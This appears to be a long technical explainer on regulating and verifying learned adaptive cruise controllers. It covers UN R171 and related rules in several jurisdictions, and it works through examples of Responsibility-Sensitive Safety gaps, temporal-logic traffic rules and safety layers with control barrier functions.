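Here v is the assisted car's speed and Δv is how much faster the other vehicle is travelling, both in metres per second. If the assisted car is travelling at 25 m/s and the approaching vehicle at 35 m/s, the gap has to be about 46 metres. An engineer can check a learned lane-change policy directly against this formula, but for following distance the carmaker has to supply its own.

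### Driver monitoring

The system must monitor whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and where the driver is looking. Above 10 km/h, the original version of R171 sets these deadlines for a driver who looks away and does not look back:

| Time since looking away | Latest permitted response | Distance covered at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | A request to watch the road | 150 m |
| 8 seconds | A stronger request, with sound or vibration | 240 m |
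| 13 seconds | An alert telling the driver to take control | 390 m |
| 18 seconds | The car starts bringing itself to a safe stop | 540 m |

The system must first prompt the driver to put their hands back on the wheel after five seconds off it, or up to ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. If the car begins to stop itself more than once, the manufacturer must make the system lock the driver out for the rest of the trip.

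These deadlines suit a driver whose attention fades gradually, but they offer little protection against a sudden mistake by the controller. If a car is 45 metres behind another and closing at 10 m/s, it will hit the other car in 4.5 seconds, half a second before the first request is due. R171 therefore also requires a separate emergency braking system, and the assistance system must not disable the emergency system's braking.

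### Limits of the system

R171 requires the manufacturer to declare the *system boundaries*, which are the conditions in which the system is designed to help, such as weather, speed or type of road. The system must aim to detect when it has crossed a boundary, then stop assisting in a controllable way and notify the driver at once. If it can tell that a boundary is approaching, it must warn the driver in good time.

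The car cannot detect some boundaries. The manufacturer must list these and convince the authority that the system is safe anyway. This could be a problem for a policy trained only behind gently braking cars, because the car cannot tell in advance how hard the one ahead will brake. The carmaker would have to retrain the policy or add something that keeps a long enough gap regardless of the policy's output.

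### The manufacturer's safety evidence

R171 combines an audit of the manufacturer's documents and processes, physical tests on a track and public roads, and monitoring of cars in use. The documents must cover faults, which ISO 26262 addresses, and hazards that arise without a fault, which ISO 21448 addresses. They must also cover foreseeable misuse and cyberattacks. The manufacturer can choose its method of analysis and keeps confidential material on its own premises, where the authority can inspect it.

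The authority also audits the manufacturer's *safety management system*, meaning the processes and responsibilities through which the company manages safety from design to operation. The company must run its own regular, independent audits and make sure its suppliers have comparable systems.

Some of the documents are easier to write for a formula than for a neural network. The manufacturer must list every input and describe how it affects the system's behaviour. For a simple hand-written cruise controller, this description is a coefficient, such as the amount of acceleration added by each extra metre of gap. In a neural network, the effect of an extra metre can depend on all the other inputs, so the manufacturer would have to describe it approximately, perhaps with graphs for typical situations.

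The authority tests only a sample of the declared functions. It simulates a failure in at least one unit, but never several failures at once. If a higher-level controller can override a function, the tests must include cases where it does so. Under this rule, the tests would probably need to include cases where a safety layer overrules a learned policy.

Manufacturers may also submit simulation results if they show that the simulator is valid for the scenario and agrees with physical tests. R171 does not explicitly extend this requirement to the simulator in which a policy was trained, although errors there could be just as harmful.

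### Reporting after sale

Under R171, a manufacturer must notify the authority as soon as practical if it learns of a serious collision in which the system was switched on, or had been within the previous five seconds. A collision is serious if someone needs medical help, or if an airbag or similar device deploys. The manufacturer must then investigate whether the system contributed to the collision and, if so, say what action it will take.

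The manufacturer also reports at least once a year on the number of equipped vehicles, the distance driven with the system active, the serious collisions it knows of, and how often the system switched itself off or had to stop the car because the driver did not respond. The report need not include drivers' corrections, such as braking in time after a policy accelerates at the wrong moment, so the most useful early evidence about a learned cruise controller may stay inside the company. The authority and manufacturer can agree to include more.

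### How R171 has changed

UNECE has expanded R171 quickly. The original version took effect on 22 September 2024, and its first supplement followed on 12 June 2025, according to *UN Regulation No. 171* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. UNECE then added two larger sets of amendments, called *series*.

| Version | Status | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 01 series | Binding since 26 September 2025 | Manoeuvres that the system starts itself, periods without requests to hold the wheel, string stability |
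| 02 series | WP.29 adopted it in June 2026 | System-initiated manoeuvres away from motorways, stronger driver monitoring |

A United Nations notice (2025) gives the date for the 01 series, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) describes the contents of the series. The 02 series must go through the same six-month objection period, so it cannot take effect before the end of 2026. Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported that BMW was the first carmaker in Germany to obtain R171 approval for a hands-off system.

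*String stability*, which is directly relevant to adaptive cruise control, means that a line of cars does not amplify a disturbance as it passes from one car to the next. If each car brakes 10% harder than the one in front, gentle braking of 1 m/s² becomes about 2.6 m/s² after ten cars. Training an RL policy behind a single simulated car doesn't account for its effect on the traffic behind it, so the policy could easily fail this requirement while earning a high reward.

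Some countries are uneasy about the pace of change. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reproduces the record of a January 2026 meeting at which China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and Norway's raised a similar question. The task force chair replied that each series adds new uses rather than correcting safety problems in earlier ones. Norway also objected that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres could bring assistance too close to automated driving. This worry is reasonable because drivers remain responsible for supervising the system even as it leaves them less to do.

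GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) listed a further proposal as under review in April 2026. It would clarify the repeatability of tests for "non-rule-based" algorithms, which include learned policies. A slight difference in speed or sensor noise can change what a neural network does, so passing a test once may be weak evidence that the system would pass again.

### The 2026 rules for automated driving systems

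On 24 June 2026, WP.29 adopted two sets of rules for automated driving systems. One is a Global Technical Regulation, in document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/139, for countries in the 1998 Agreement. The other is UN Regulation 185, for countries that use type approval. Both apply to systems that perform the whole driving task and do not cover driver assistance, so they create no approval route or new duties for a learned adaptive cruise control.

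They are still worth comparing with R171, because they show what regulators expect when no driver is supervising. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* summarises the technical regulation, which has four main elements:

- *Audited safety management.* The manufacturer must manage safety throughout the system's life, and auditors check that it does.
- *Credible test environments.* The manufacturer combines simulation, track tests and road tests, and has to show that each gives trustworthy results.
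- *A safety case.* The manufacturer must argue, with evidence, that the system can safely perform the whole driving task.
- *In-service monitoring.* The manufacturer keeps checking and reporting on the system's safety after sale.

The draft regulation requires the system to be free from unreasonable risk and at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. It did not set a single performance threshold, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The comparison is stricter than the one in R171, whose definition refers to manual driving in general, including by people who are neither competent nor careful.

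Regulation 185 will enter into force around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of member countries object. The official notice shows that the UN sent them the draft on 30 July 2026, which gives them six months to respond (United Nations, 2026). R171 followed the same timetable. The UN circulated it on 22 March 2024, and it took effect exactly six months later (United Nations, 2024). Press reports disagree on the date for Regulation 185. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UNECE official who expected January 2027, while electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported on 13 July 2026 that it was about a month away.

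Until then, the main UN rule for Level 3 is Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping. It lets a car drive itself within its lane on motorways while the driver does something else, provided the driver can take over on request. UNECE first limited it to 60 km/h and later raised the limit to 130 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *FADS task force status report to GRVA* lists R157 and R171 among the regulations that UNECE is adjusting to fit the new rules.

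The motoring federation FIA supports the 2026 rules but warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating them as definitive proof that the technology works. Much will depend on how authorities judge a safety case. UNECE has been drafting guidance for those authorities, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) says it explains the requirements without adding to them.

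### The EU, the United States and China

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before sale | An authority approves the type of vehicle | The manufacturer certifies its own vehicles | The government approves the model |
| Rules for combined steering and speed assistance | R171 | No dedicated federal standard | In January 2026, a national standard was in preparation |
| Software updates | The authority decides whether a change to the approved type needs more tests or a new approval | The manufacturer needs no prior approval | The manufacturer files updates with the government |

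The EU added R171 to its General Safety Regulation from 1 September 2025, according to NQA's *EU Regulation 2025/1122* (2025). The EU already had a separate type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles. According to the text on EUR-Lex, that regulation supplements tests with evidence from the manufacturer and a safety management system.

The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for AI in cars to vehicle law. Its duties for high-risk AI, such as risk management and human oversight, do not apply directly to vehicles covered by type-approval legislation, but the European Commission must take those duties into account when it writes new technical rules for vehicles. A carmaker therefore does not need a separate AI Act assessment for a learned cruise controller, though future vehicle rules may contain similar requirements.

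In the US, a carmaker can sell a learned assistance function without showing anyone how it was trained or tested. The car must still meet the federal standards for brakes and other equipment. NHTSA can find a safety defect even in a car that meets every standard. It also requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems. American officials helped write the 2026 rules for automated driving, and said in January that they would publish the draft for public comment. Under the 1998 Agreement, a country that votes for a technical regulation must consider adopting it but may decide not to.

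China's representative said at the same January meeting that China was basing its national rules for automated driving on the UN draft and adding more detailed provisions.

In September 2025, China's market regulator also announced a recall over driver assistance, covering about 117,000 Xiaomi SU7 electric cars. With motorway assistance switched on, the cars might not adequately recognise, warn of or handle some extreme situations, which raised the risk of a crash if the driver did not step in. Xiaomi fixed the problem with an over-the-air software update. The regulator did not describe a broken part, so the failure resembles a functional insufficiency under ISO 21448.

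### May a car keep learning after sale?

Type-approval rules make it very difficult for each car to keep adjusting its own policy as it drives, but they allow the company, under conditions, to retrain the policy centrally on fleet data and send out the result.

R171 does not specifically ban learning, but approval applies to a type of vehicle, meaning vehicles that do not differ in essential ways. If every car learned from its own journeys, two cars that left the factory with the same policy would soon behave differently, and neither would necessarily match the car the authority tested. R171 also requires a new software identification whenever a change alters what a unit does for the purposes of the regulation, and a policy that adjusted itself many times a day could hardly meet that requirement. A carmaker might be able to defend a narrower form of learning, such as adapting the headway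 to the driver's habits within a range the authority had already assessed.

Central retraining comes under UN Regulation 156 on software updates, which R171 requires manufacturers to follow. R156's definition of software includes data, so replacing a network's parameters is an update even if the code stays the same. The manufacturer must have a certified process for managing updates. Before each update, it must determine which vehicles will receive the update, whether they are compatible with it, and whether the update affects anything covered by an approval. The manufacturer must also keep records, tell owners about the update, and make sure a failed installation leaves the car safe.

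When an update changes the approved type, the manufacturer must notify the authority. If the change is unlikely to have appreciable adverse effects, the authority can record a *revision* of the documents. If it wants more tests, or if details on the approval form have changed, it issues an *extension*. It can also require a new approval. The table shows how this would probably work for three versions of a retrained policy.

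| Retrained policy | Likely result under R171 |
|---|---|
| Brakes more smoothly, with the same functions and limits | Revision, if the evidence shows no loss of safety |
| Continues to assist in heavy rain, where the old one switched off | Extension, with further tests |
| Starts lane changes by itself, under an approval to the original version | Extension to a later series, or a new approval |

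Retraining can change a system's behaviour in any scenario, so an authority needs evidence from many scenarios before it can judge that adverse effects are unlikely. The manufacturer also first judges whether the type has changed, so the authority relies on the company's tests to learn that there is a change to examine.

An American carmaker can send out a retrained policy without approval, but it must file a recall if the update corrects a safety defect. Chinese rules from February 2025 require manufacturers to file updates with the government and get approval for those involving automated driving functions.

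Monitoring continues after an update. If a manufacturer changes the system significantly during the year, its R171 report must distinguish between the versions. However, crashes are too rare for this to reveal a problem quickly. Suppose cars with the old policy had 20 serious collisions in 100 million kilometres, and cars with the new one have had three in 10 million. The new rate is 50% higher, but if the two policies were equally safe, there would still be three or more collisions in 10 million kilometres about a third of the time. To tell whether the update had made the car less safe, the company would need more driving data or a more frequent warning sign, such as drivers' corrections.

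UNECE delegates have also discussed a broader approach to AI that changes over time. A presentation listed by GlobalAutoRegs proposes an "AI management system" alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It would cover how a company handles its data, develops and tests its models, controls changes and monitors operation. Like much of R171, it would regulate the company's processes and let engineers set the technical limits on the controller.

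## How does a safety goal become a condition that a controller can be checked against?

Engineers cannot check a controller directly against the goal "do not hit the vehicle in front", because a car that has not crashed may already be too close to stop in time. They need a condition they can evaluate from present measurements, such as a minimum gap. To derive one, they have to define harm, decide what the other driver might do, and state how soon and how hard the controlled car will brake.

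The alternative is to drive and count crashes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, estimated that showing a rate of one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that any change to the planning software would mean driving those miles again. The three, who worked at the driver assistance supplier Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules under which a car never causes a crash as long as certain assumptions hold. The simplest rule gives a minimum following distance.

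### From the goal to a minimum gap

Suppose two cars are travelling in the same lane at 20 m/s (72 km/h). Harm here means the gap between them reaches zero. This definition does not cover a third car hitting the rear one from behind.

The next step is to assume limits on what the front car can do. In this example, it may brake at up to 8 m/s² and never reverses. Some limit is necessary. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) gives the example of a comet that hits the front car and stops it instantly, a case that RSS deliberately excludes.

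The rear car needs 0.5 seconds to start braking, during which it might accelerate at up to 3 m/s², and then it brakes at 6 m/s² or more. Allowing for that acceleration is useful for a learned controller, because the result then holds whatever the policy does in that half second, provided it stays within the acceleration limit.

In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.4 metres while reacting and reaches 21.5 m/s. It needs another 38.5 metres to stop, or 48.9 metres in total. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the rear car has to start at least 23.9 metres behind it.

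### The RSS distance formula

The same calculation for any pair of speeds is:

d = max(0, vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| d | Minimum safe gap, from bumper to bumper | 23.9 m |
| v | Speed of the rear car | 20 m/s |
| u | Speed of the front car | 20 m/s |
| ρ | Response time of the rear car | 0.5 s |
| a | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during the response time | 3 m/s² |
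| b | Braking that the rear car is sure to reach afterwards | 6 m/s² |
| B | Hardest braking assumed for the front car | 8 m/s² |

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while reacting. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a negative result when the front car is pulling away fast enough to make the sum negative.

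RSS pairs this distance with a *proper response*. When the gap falls below d, the rear car has ρ seconds to react and must then brake at b or harder until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, because when the gap first becomes too short, there is still just enough room for the response to prevent a collision, and the same reasoning applies each later time.

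An engineer can therefore check a learned controller from a log of speeds and gaps, without examining its neural network. If the gap falls to 23 metres with both cars at 20 m/s, the controller must be braking at 6 m/s² or more half a second later, unless the gap has recovered. That is hard braking for a gap less than a metre too short. Hasuo acknowledges that proper responses can be uncomfortable, so a good cruise controller would normally stay well above the minimum gap.

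The proof also holds only if b is smaller than B, so that the gap is shortest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. This fails if the rear car has much better brakes. Suppose it can brake at 8 m/s² and follows a lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s², with the other values unchanged. The formula gives a minimum gap of zero, but the car would hit the lorry from any gap shorter than about 2.4 metres. The car gets closer to the lorry during its reaction time, and the collision happens while both vehicles are still moving.

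### How much the assumptions matter

If the rear car is guaranteed to brake at only 3 m/s² rather than 6 m/s², the distance it needs to stop after reacting doubles from 38.5 to 77 metres, and the minimum gap rises from 23.9 to 62.4 metres. Braking at 6 m/s² is close to an emergency stop, while 3 m/s² is fairly gentle, so the designer must choose between a short gap with harsh braking and a long gap with mild braking. On a busy motorway, other drivers would keep moving into a 62-metre gap, and each one would put the car back below its minimum.

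| Change to the first example | Minimum gap at 20 m/s |
|---|---|
| None | 23.9 m |
| The rear car does not accelerate while reacting | 18.3 m |
| The front car can stop instantly | 48.9 m |
| The rear car brakes at 3 m/s² | 62.4 m |
| The response time is 2 seconds | 77.3 m |

Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which accompanies the company's RSS software, gives two seconds as a common-sense response time for a human driver. The last row therefore shows roughly how much room a supervising driver would need to take over the braking, pessimistically assuming that the car accelerates for the full two seconds.

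Road conditions change these values too. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) points out that if a car always kept a worst-case distance long enough for an icy hill, few people would want to use it on dry, flat roads. The paper proposes dividing the operational design domain (the conditions in which a function is meant to work) into small regions, each with its own limits and its own proof. The car would then have to identify which region it was in, and an undetected patch of ice would invalidate the calculation.

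### Comparison with a fixed headway time

Mobileye's *RSS explained the five rules for autonomous vehicle safety* contrasts RSS with the simpler rule taught to learner drivers, which is to leave a gap of two or three seconds, or 40 to 60 metres at 20 m/s. Adaptive cruise control also uses a headway time, often a shorter one. The table compares the gap at a 1.5-second headway with the RSS distance under the first set of assumptions.

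| Rear car | Front car | RSS minimum | Gap at 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 10.1 m | 15 m |
| 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 23.9 m | 30 m |
| 30 m/s | 30 m/s | 41.8 m | 45 m |
| 30 m/s | 20 m/s | 73.1 m | 45 m |

A headway of 1.5 seconds is enough in the first three cases, though at 30 m/s it leaves only about three metres to spare. In the last case it falls 28 metres short, because headway time does not depend on the front car's speed. A controller could hold its headway perfectly in steady traffic and still be too close when it catches up with a slower car.

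UN Regulation 157, the rule for automated lane keeping, partly corrects for speed by raising the minimum headway from 1.0 second at 7 km/h to 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, at 60 km/h, according to the original text reproduced on the legal research site Lexploria. For two cars at 60 km/h, the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model gives a minimum gap of 18.9 metres if the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² and 46.4 metres if it brakes at 3 m/s². A car at the regulation's minimum headway therefore could not rely on gentle braking alone.

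### Models of a competent driver

A regulator can also ask whether a competent human driver would have avoided the crash. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) forbids an automated system from causing any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, from the European Commission's research centre, explains that the regulation provides two computer models of drivers to separate preventable situations from unpreventable ones. ISO 34502, a standard for testing automated driving through scenarios, draws on the same idea.

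These models often use *time to collision*, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) compares four ways of deciding when and how to brake. The table covers a case where another car cuts in, and takes some of its values from *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024).

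| Model | When the car brakes | How hard it brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Time-to-collision rule in R157 | 0.35 s after time to collision falls below a threshold that depends on speed | 6 m/s² |
| Competent and careful driver | At least 1.15 s after the other car starts to leave its lane, once time to collision is under 2 s | 7.6 m/s², reached in 0.6 s |
| Fuzzy Safety Model | As soon as either of two risk measures rises above zero | In proportion to the risk, up to 6 m/s² |
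| RSS | When the gaps ahead and to the side are both too short | At least the assumed minimum |

With the competent and careful driver's reaction and braking values, and ignoring the two-second threshold, a car at 20 m/s would need a gap of about 30 metres to avoid a front car braking at 8 m/s², which is close to the first RSS result. The important difference is what triggers the braking. If two cars travel one metre apart at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, so a model that brakes only when this time falls does not respond to tailgating, whereas the RSS condition is violated immediately.

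Olleja and colleagues tested the two driver models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car cut in, recorded during a large American driving study. They removed each driver's evasive action from the recording and had each model drive instead. The competent and careful driver model generally braked later than the human drivers had, and crashed in three of the 38 cases. The Fuzzy Safety Model generally braked much earlier, perhaps because it reacts too strongly to small sideways movements. The sample somewhat favours the human drivers because it excludes crashes, but only three of the 685 events it was drawn from were crashes. The test did not cover following in a single lane, where human braking is easier to model.

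A benchmark driver who reacts too late makes some preventable crashes look unpreventable, so a carmaker could pass the comparison with a system that performs worse than real drivers. RSS avoids this problem by basing its conditions on physics, but someone still has to choose the parameter values.

### IEEE 2846 and the choice of parameters

IEEE 2846, published by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers in April 2022, is a standard on what an automated driving system should assume about other road users. For each of several scenarios, it sets out a minimum list of "reasonably foreseeable" behaviours that developers must take into account in their safety models. RSS is one such model. The introductory slides in IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) use the example of whether a driver would expect a pedestrian beside the road to jump sideways into it without warning.

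For car following, a relevant assumption is that the front car may brake, up to some limit. It is easier to agree on this kind of assumption than on the value of the limit, and IEEE 3321, a companion to IEEE 2846, gives guidance on finding suitable values and ranges. According to *WG*, the IEEE page of the group that wrote both documents, IEEE 2846 does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and following it does not guarantee the whole system's safety. IEEE 2846 is written for automated driving systems, so a maker of adaptive cruise control would be drawing on it voluntarily.

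In the RSS formula, the rear car's response time and braking depend on its own equipment, and its maker can measure them. The front car's braking is a judgement about how other people drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that regulators should set such values, because assuming very hard braking produces a car that obstructs traffic and assuming gentle braking produces one that sometimes crashes. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness".

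Regulators have mostly not set RSS parameters for driver assistance. R171 leaves the following distance to the carmaker, who therefore also chooses the parameters, so two carmakers could both claim to follow RSS and keep very different distances. Intel calls its own parameter values "only suggestions". Hasuo quotes a set with a response time of 0.3 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s² and braking of 4 m/s², which gives a minimum gap of 34 metres at 20 m/s.

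RSS was designed for self-driving cars, but *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts it to driver assistance, with a system that brakes early to help a human driver follow the rules. The mathematical guarantee holds only if everyone involved follows them.

### Rules about order and time

Whether a car keeps a minimum gap can be checked from the present state alone, but other traffic rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, a single snapshot of a car crossing a lane line doesn't show whether it signalled in time.

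*Temporal logic* is a notation for such rules. It combines statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the indicator is on", with operators for time. G means "always", F means "eventually", and U means "until". An arrow means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Whenever a vehicle is ahead, keep the minimum gap | G(vehicle ahead → gap > d) |
| While crossing the lane line, keep the indicator on until lane keeping resumes | G(crossing → (indicator on U lane keeping on)) |
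| Do not cross within three seconds of starting to signal | G(signal starts → G[0,3] ¬crossing) |

The first formula corresponds to German traffic law, which generally requires a distance "large enough" for the driver to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) turns this requirement into a distance formula much like the RSS one, but assumes no acceleration during the reaction time. With the values from the first example, the *SanDRA* formula gives 18.3 metres.

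The second formula follows the lane-change procedure in UN Regulation 157. The car must turn on the indicator, suspend lane keeping, move towards the line, cross it, resume lane keeping and turn off the indicator, in that order. The regulation defines crossing as beginning when the outer edge of the front tyre passes the outer edge of the line, and ending when the rear wheels are completely across. Without definitions like these, two engineers could apply the same formula to the same log and get different results.

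The three-second limit in the last formula is invented to show how durations work. Basic linear temporal logic can express order but not duration, as *TR2MTL* (2024) explains. Metric temporal logic adds time intervals such as [0,3]. A car that starts to signal at 10 seconds and crosses the line at 12 violates the rule, even though it acted in the right order. Signal temporal logic, a related notation, can also measure the margin by which a car satisfies or breaks a rule. If the minimum gap is 23.9 metres and the actual gap is 30, the margin is 6.1 metres.

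A policy whose only inputs are the current positions and speeds cannot reliably learn such a rule, because those inputs do not include when the indicator came on. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with a *reward machine*, a small program that tracks which stage of a manoeuvre the car has reached and gives the reward for that stage.

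Temporal logic can describe dangerous traffic as well as correct driving. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses "eventually" and "until" to describe disturbances such as a cut-in, and uses the RSS distance to determine when the situation becomes critical. An engineer could use such formulas to search driving logs for situations worth testing.

Translating traffic law into formal rules is slow. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) surveyed earlier attempts and found that several groups had formalised safe distance, but many rules for more complex manoeuvres still lacked a concrete version. *TR2MTL* proposes using a large language model for the translation. A person would still need to check each result, because a valid formula can mean something different from the law.

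### Requirements that resist a formula

Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, found that formalising "never collide" takes tedious work, though it sounds easy. If the assumptions about other vehicles are too broad, the only provably safe action may be to stand still, even at a city junction. Safety also requires drivers to obey many traffic rules besides avoiding collisions.

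A missed detection is a harder problem, because the formula depends on the same sensors that failed. If the radar misses a low trailer, the controller registers no vehicle ahead, so the rule "whenever a vehicle is ahead, keep the minimum gap" is automatically satisfied while the car drives into the trailer. Smaller errors also matter, because if the car measures the front car's speed as 21 m/s when it is really 20 m/s, the calculated minimum gap is 2.6 metres too short.

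Tests in simulation can hide this weakness completely. Yan and colleagues use a safe distance in both the reward and the selection of actions, but their controller gets the exact positions and speeds of other cars from the simulator. It can't miss a vehicle, so the results don't show what would happen if it did. Engineers can set a limit on how often the sensors may miss a vehicle and test against it, but that is a statistical requirement on the sensors. They can't check it at each moment on the road, because the car cannot detect when its sensors have missed a vehicle.

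Overreliance by the driver is difficult for a different reason. R171's time limits cover where the driver looks and whether their hands are on the wheel, but a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. A very reliable controller may make this worse, since a driver who has not needed to intervene for months has little reason to expect to intervene in the next minute. Studies of real drivers can show how common the problem is, but they can't establish that a particular driver is ready to intervene.

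### When a tidy condition misses the hazard

One objection to formal conditions is that they draw attention to whatever is easy to write down. Suppose a radar reflection from a bridge looks like a stationary car. The controller calculates that the gap is too short and brakes the car at 6 m/s², as RSS requires, and the vehicle behind runs into it. The log would show full compliance with the following-distance rule, so a team that defined safety as compliance would have no reason to change anything.

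Hazard analysis offers a partial answer, because it starts from the ways people could get hurt and continues after a team has written a formula. ISO 21448 prescribes a repeated search for hazards, in which the team would identify unnecessary braking as a hazard of its own. The team might then require a second sensor to confirm an obstacle before the car brakes hard. *Safety First for Automated Driving* (Wood, Robbel and colleagues, 2019), a guide from eleven companies including BMW, Intel and Volkswagen, similarly treats traffic rules, perception and the state of the user as separate parts of a design.

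Writing down the assumptions helps this process. If data from customers' cars show vehicles ahead braking at 9 m/s², the team knows its limit of 8 m/s² is wrong and the minimum gap at 20 m/s should be 26.7 metres, not 23.9. An engineer would find it much harder to locate the same mistake in the parameters of a neural network. Even so, repeated analysis finds only the hazards that someone thinks of or that appear in the data.

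Each new condition can also conflict with existing ones. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a rule that would make a car speed up when another approaches fast from behind. If the vehicle in front brakes at the same time, the car would have to accelerate and brake at once. They leave the rule out, which keeps the proof simple and makes the driver behind responsible for the remaining risk. The people in the car face the same risk of injury whoever is responsible, so a carmaker would still have to include it in the hazard analysis.

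## How does an add-on safety layer work?

A safety layer, also called a safety filter or a shield, sits between the policy and the vehicle. It checks each proposed action against a model of what could happen next, and either passes the action on or changes it. It applies conditions such as a minimum gap while the car is moving, whereas checking a driving log finds violations only after the car has come too close.

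*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes such layers as independent of the policy because they check only the action it proposes. The same layer can therefore supervise an untrained network that acts almost at random, the finished policy, or a later version retrained on fleet data. How well the layer protects the car depends on the model and on the measurements it receives.

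### Why checking the present state is too late

Suppose a car is 3 metres from a stationary obstacle and travelling at 6 m/s. A collision check passes because the car hasn't hit anything yet. But if the brakes can deliver at most 5 m/s², the car needs 6² / (2 × 5) = 3.6 metres to stop. Even under full braking, it will hit the obstacle at about 2.4 m/s, whether the policy, the safety layer or the driver applies the brakes.

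Hess and colleagues divide states into three groups. In a *harmful state*, a collision has happened. In a *potential collision state*, it has not, but some disturbance within the assumed limits can cause one no matter how the car responds. The rest are *safe states*, from which some permitted control can avoid harm indefinitely. For the car at 6 m/s, gaps between zero and 3.6 metres are potential collision states, and a layer has to act before the car enters them.

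### Safe sets and backup controllers

A set of states is *invariant* under a controller if a car that starts in the set stays there as long as that controller drives. The set is *robustly* invariant if this holds for every disturbance within the assumed bound. A *safe set* is a robustly invariant set that contains no harmful states, and the controller that keeps the car inside it is the *backup controller*.

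The rule "keep a gap of at least v²/10 metres", where v is the car's speed in m/s, defines a safe set for a car that can brake at 5 m/s². Full braking shortens the stopping distance at the same rate as the car uses up the gap, so a car that starts with just enough room still has enough until it stops. The rule "stay at least 3 metres away" does not define a safe set, since a car 3.1 metres from the obstacle at 6 m/s will break it even under full braking.

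In RSS, the proper response acts as the backup controller, and the front car's braking is the disturbance. States where the gap exceeds the RSS minimum are not strictly invariant, because the gap can fall below that minimum while the rear car responds, but the RSS proof also covers the states reached during that response.

The simplest safety layer follows a switching rule:

applied action = backup controller's action, if the state is on the edge of the safe set
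applied action = policy's action, otherwise

While the car is inside the safe set, the policy can take any action, including exploratory ones. The safety guarantee assumes that the car starts inside the set. On a road, another vehicle can cut in and put the car outside the set without warning, and the layer can then only try to limit the damage.

### The braking example

Hess and colleagues compare two safety layers on a car that starts at 6 m/s, 8 metres from an obstacle, and can brake at up to 5 m/s². The policy always commands zero acceleration, regardless of the obstacle.

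The switching layer does nothing until the gap to the obstacle shrinks to the stopping distance of 3.6 metres. The car travels 4.4 metres before that happens, which takes about 0.73 seconds. The layer then brakes at 5 m/s² for 1.2 seconds, and the car stops just as it reaches the obstacle.

The second layer uses a *control barrier function*, a function that is non-negative on the safe set and limits how fast the car may approach the set's edge. Here it is the room left over after an emergency stop:

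h = d − v²/10

where d is the gap in metres and v is the speed. At the start, h is 8 − 3.6 = 4.4 metres. Hess and colleagues require that h never shrink faster than 2h per second, so the car may use up a large margin quickly but a small one only slowly.

The gap changes at a rate of −v. If a is the acceleration, v²/10 changes at a rate of va/5. The requirement is therefore:

−v − va/5 ≥ −2(d − v²/10)

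Solving for the acceleration gives the highest value the layer will allow:

a ≤ −5 + 10d/v − v

The layer has to intervene once this limit falls below zero, the acceleration that the policy commands. Setting a to zero gives d = v(v + 5)/10, which is 6.6 metres at 6 m/s. At that distance the margin h is 3 metres, so it may shrink by at most 6 metres per second, which is the speed at which the car is closing the gap.

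The table shows how the two runs continue, calculated from these formulas.

| Gap | Switching layer: speed | Switching layer: braking | Barrier layer: speed | Barrier layer: braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.6 m | 6.0 m/s | 0 | 6.0 m/s | 0, about to start |
| 4.0 m | 6.0 m/s | 0 | 5.3 m/s | 2.7 m/s² |
| 2.0 m | 4.5 m/s | 5.0 m/s² | 3.9 m/s | 3.7 m/s² |
| 0.5 m | 2.2 m/s | 5.0 m/s² | 1.8 m/s | 4.0 m/s² |

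The barrier layer brakes earlier than the switching layer and never much harder than 4 m/s². It also increases braking gradually, whereas the switching layer goes from no braking to full braking at once.

Both calculations assume that the layer can act at any instant. A real controller acts in steps, and with a step of 0.1 seconds the car covers 0.6 metres between decisions. The switching layer would measure gaps of 4.4, 3.8 and then 3.2 metres. At 3.8 metres the car still has room to stop, so the layer lets the policy continue. At 3.2 metres it brakes fully, but the car still hits the obstacle at 2 m/s.

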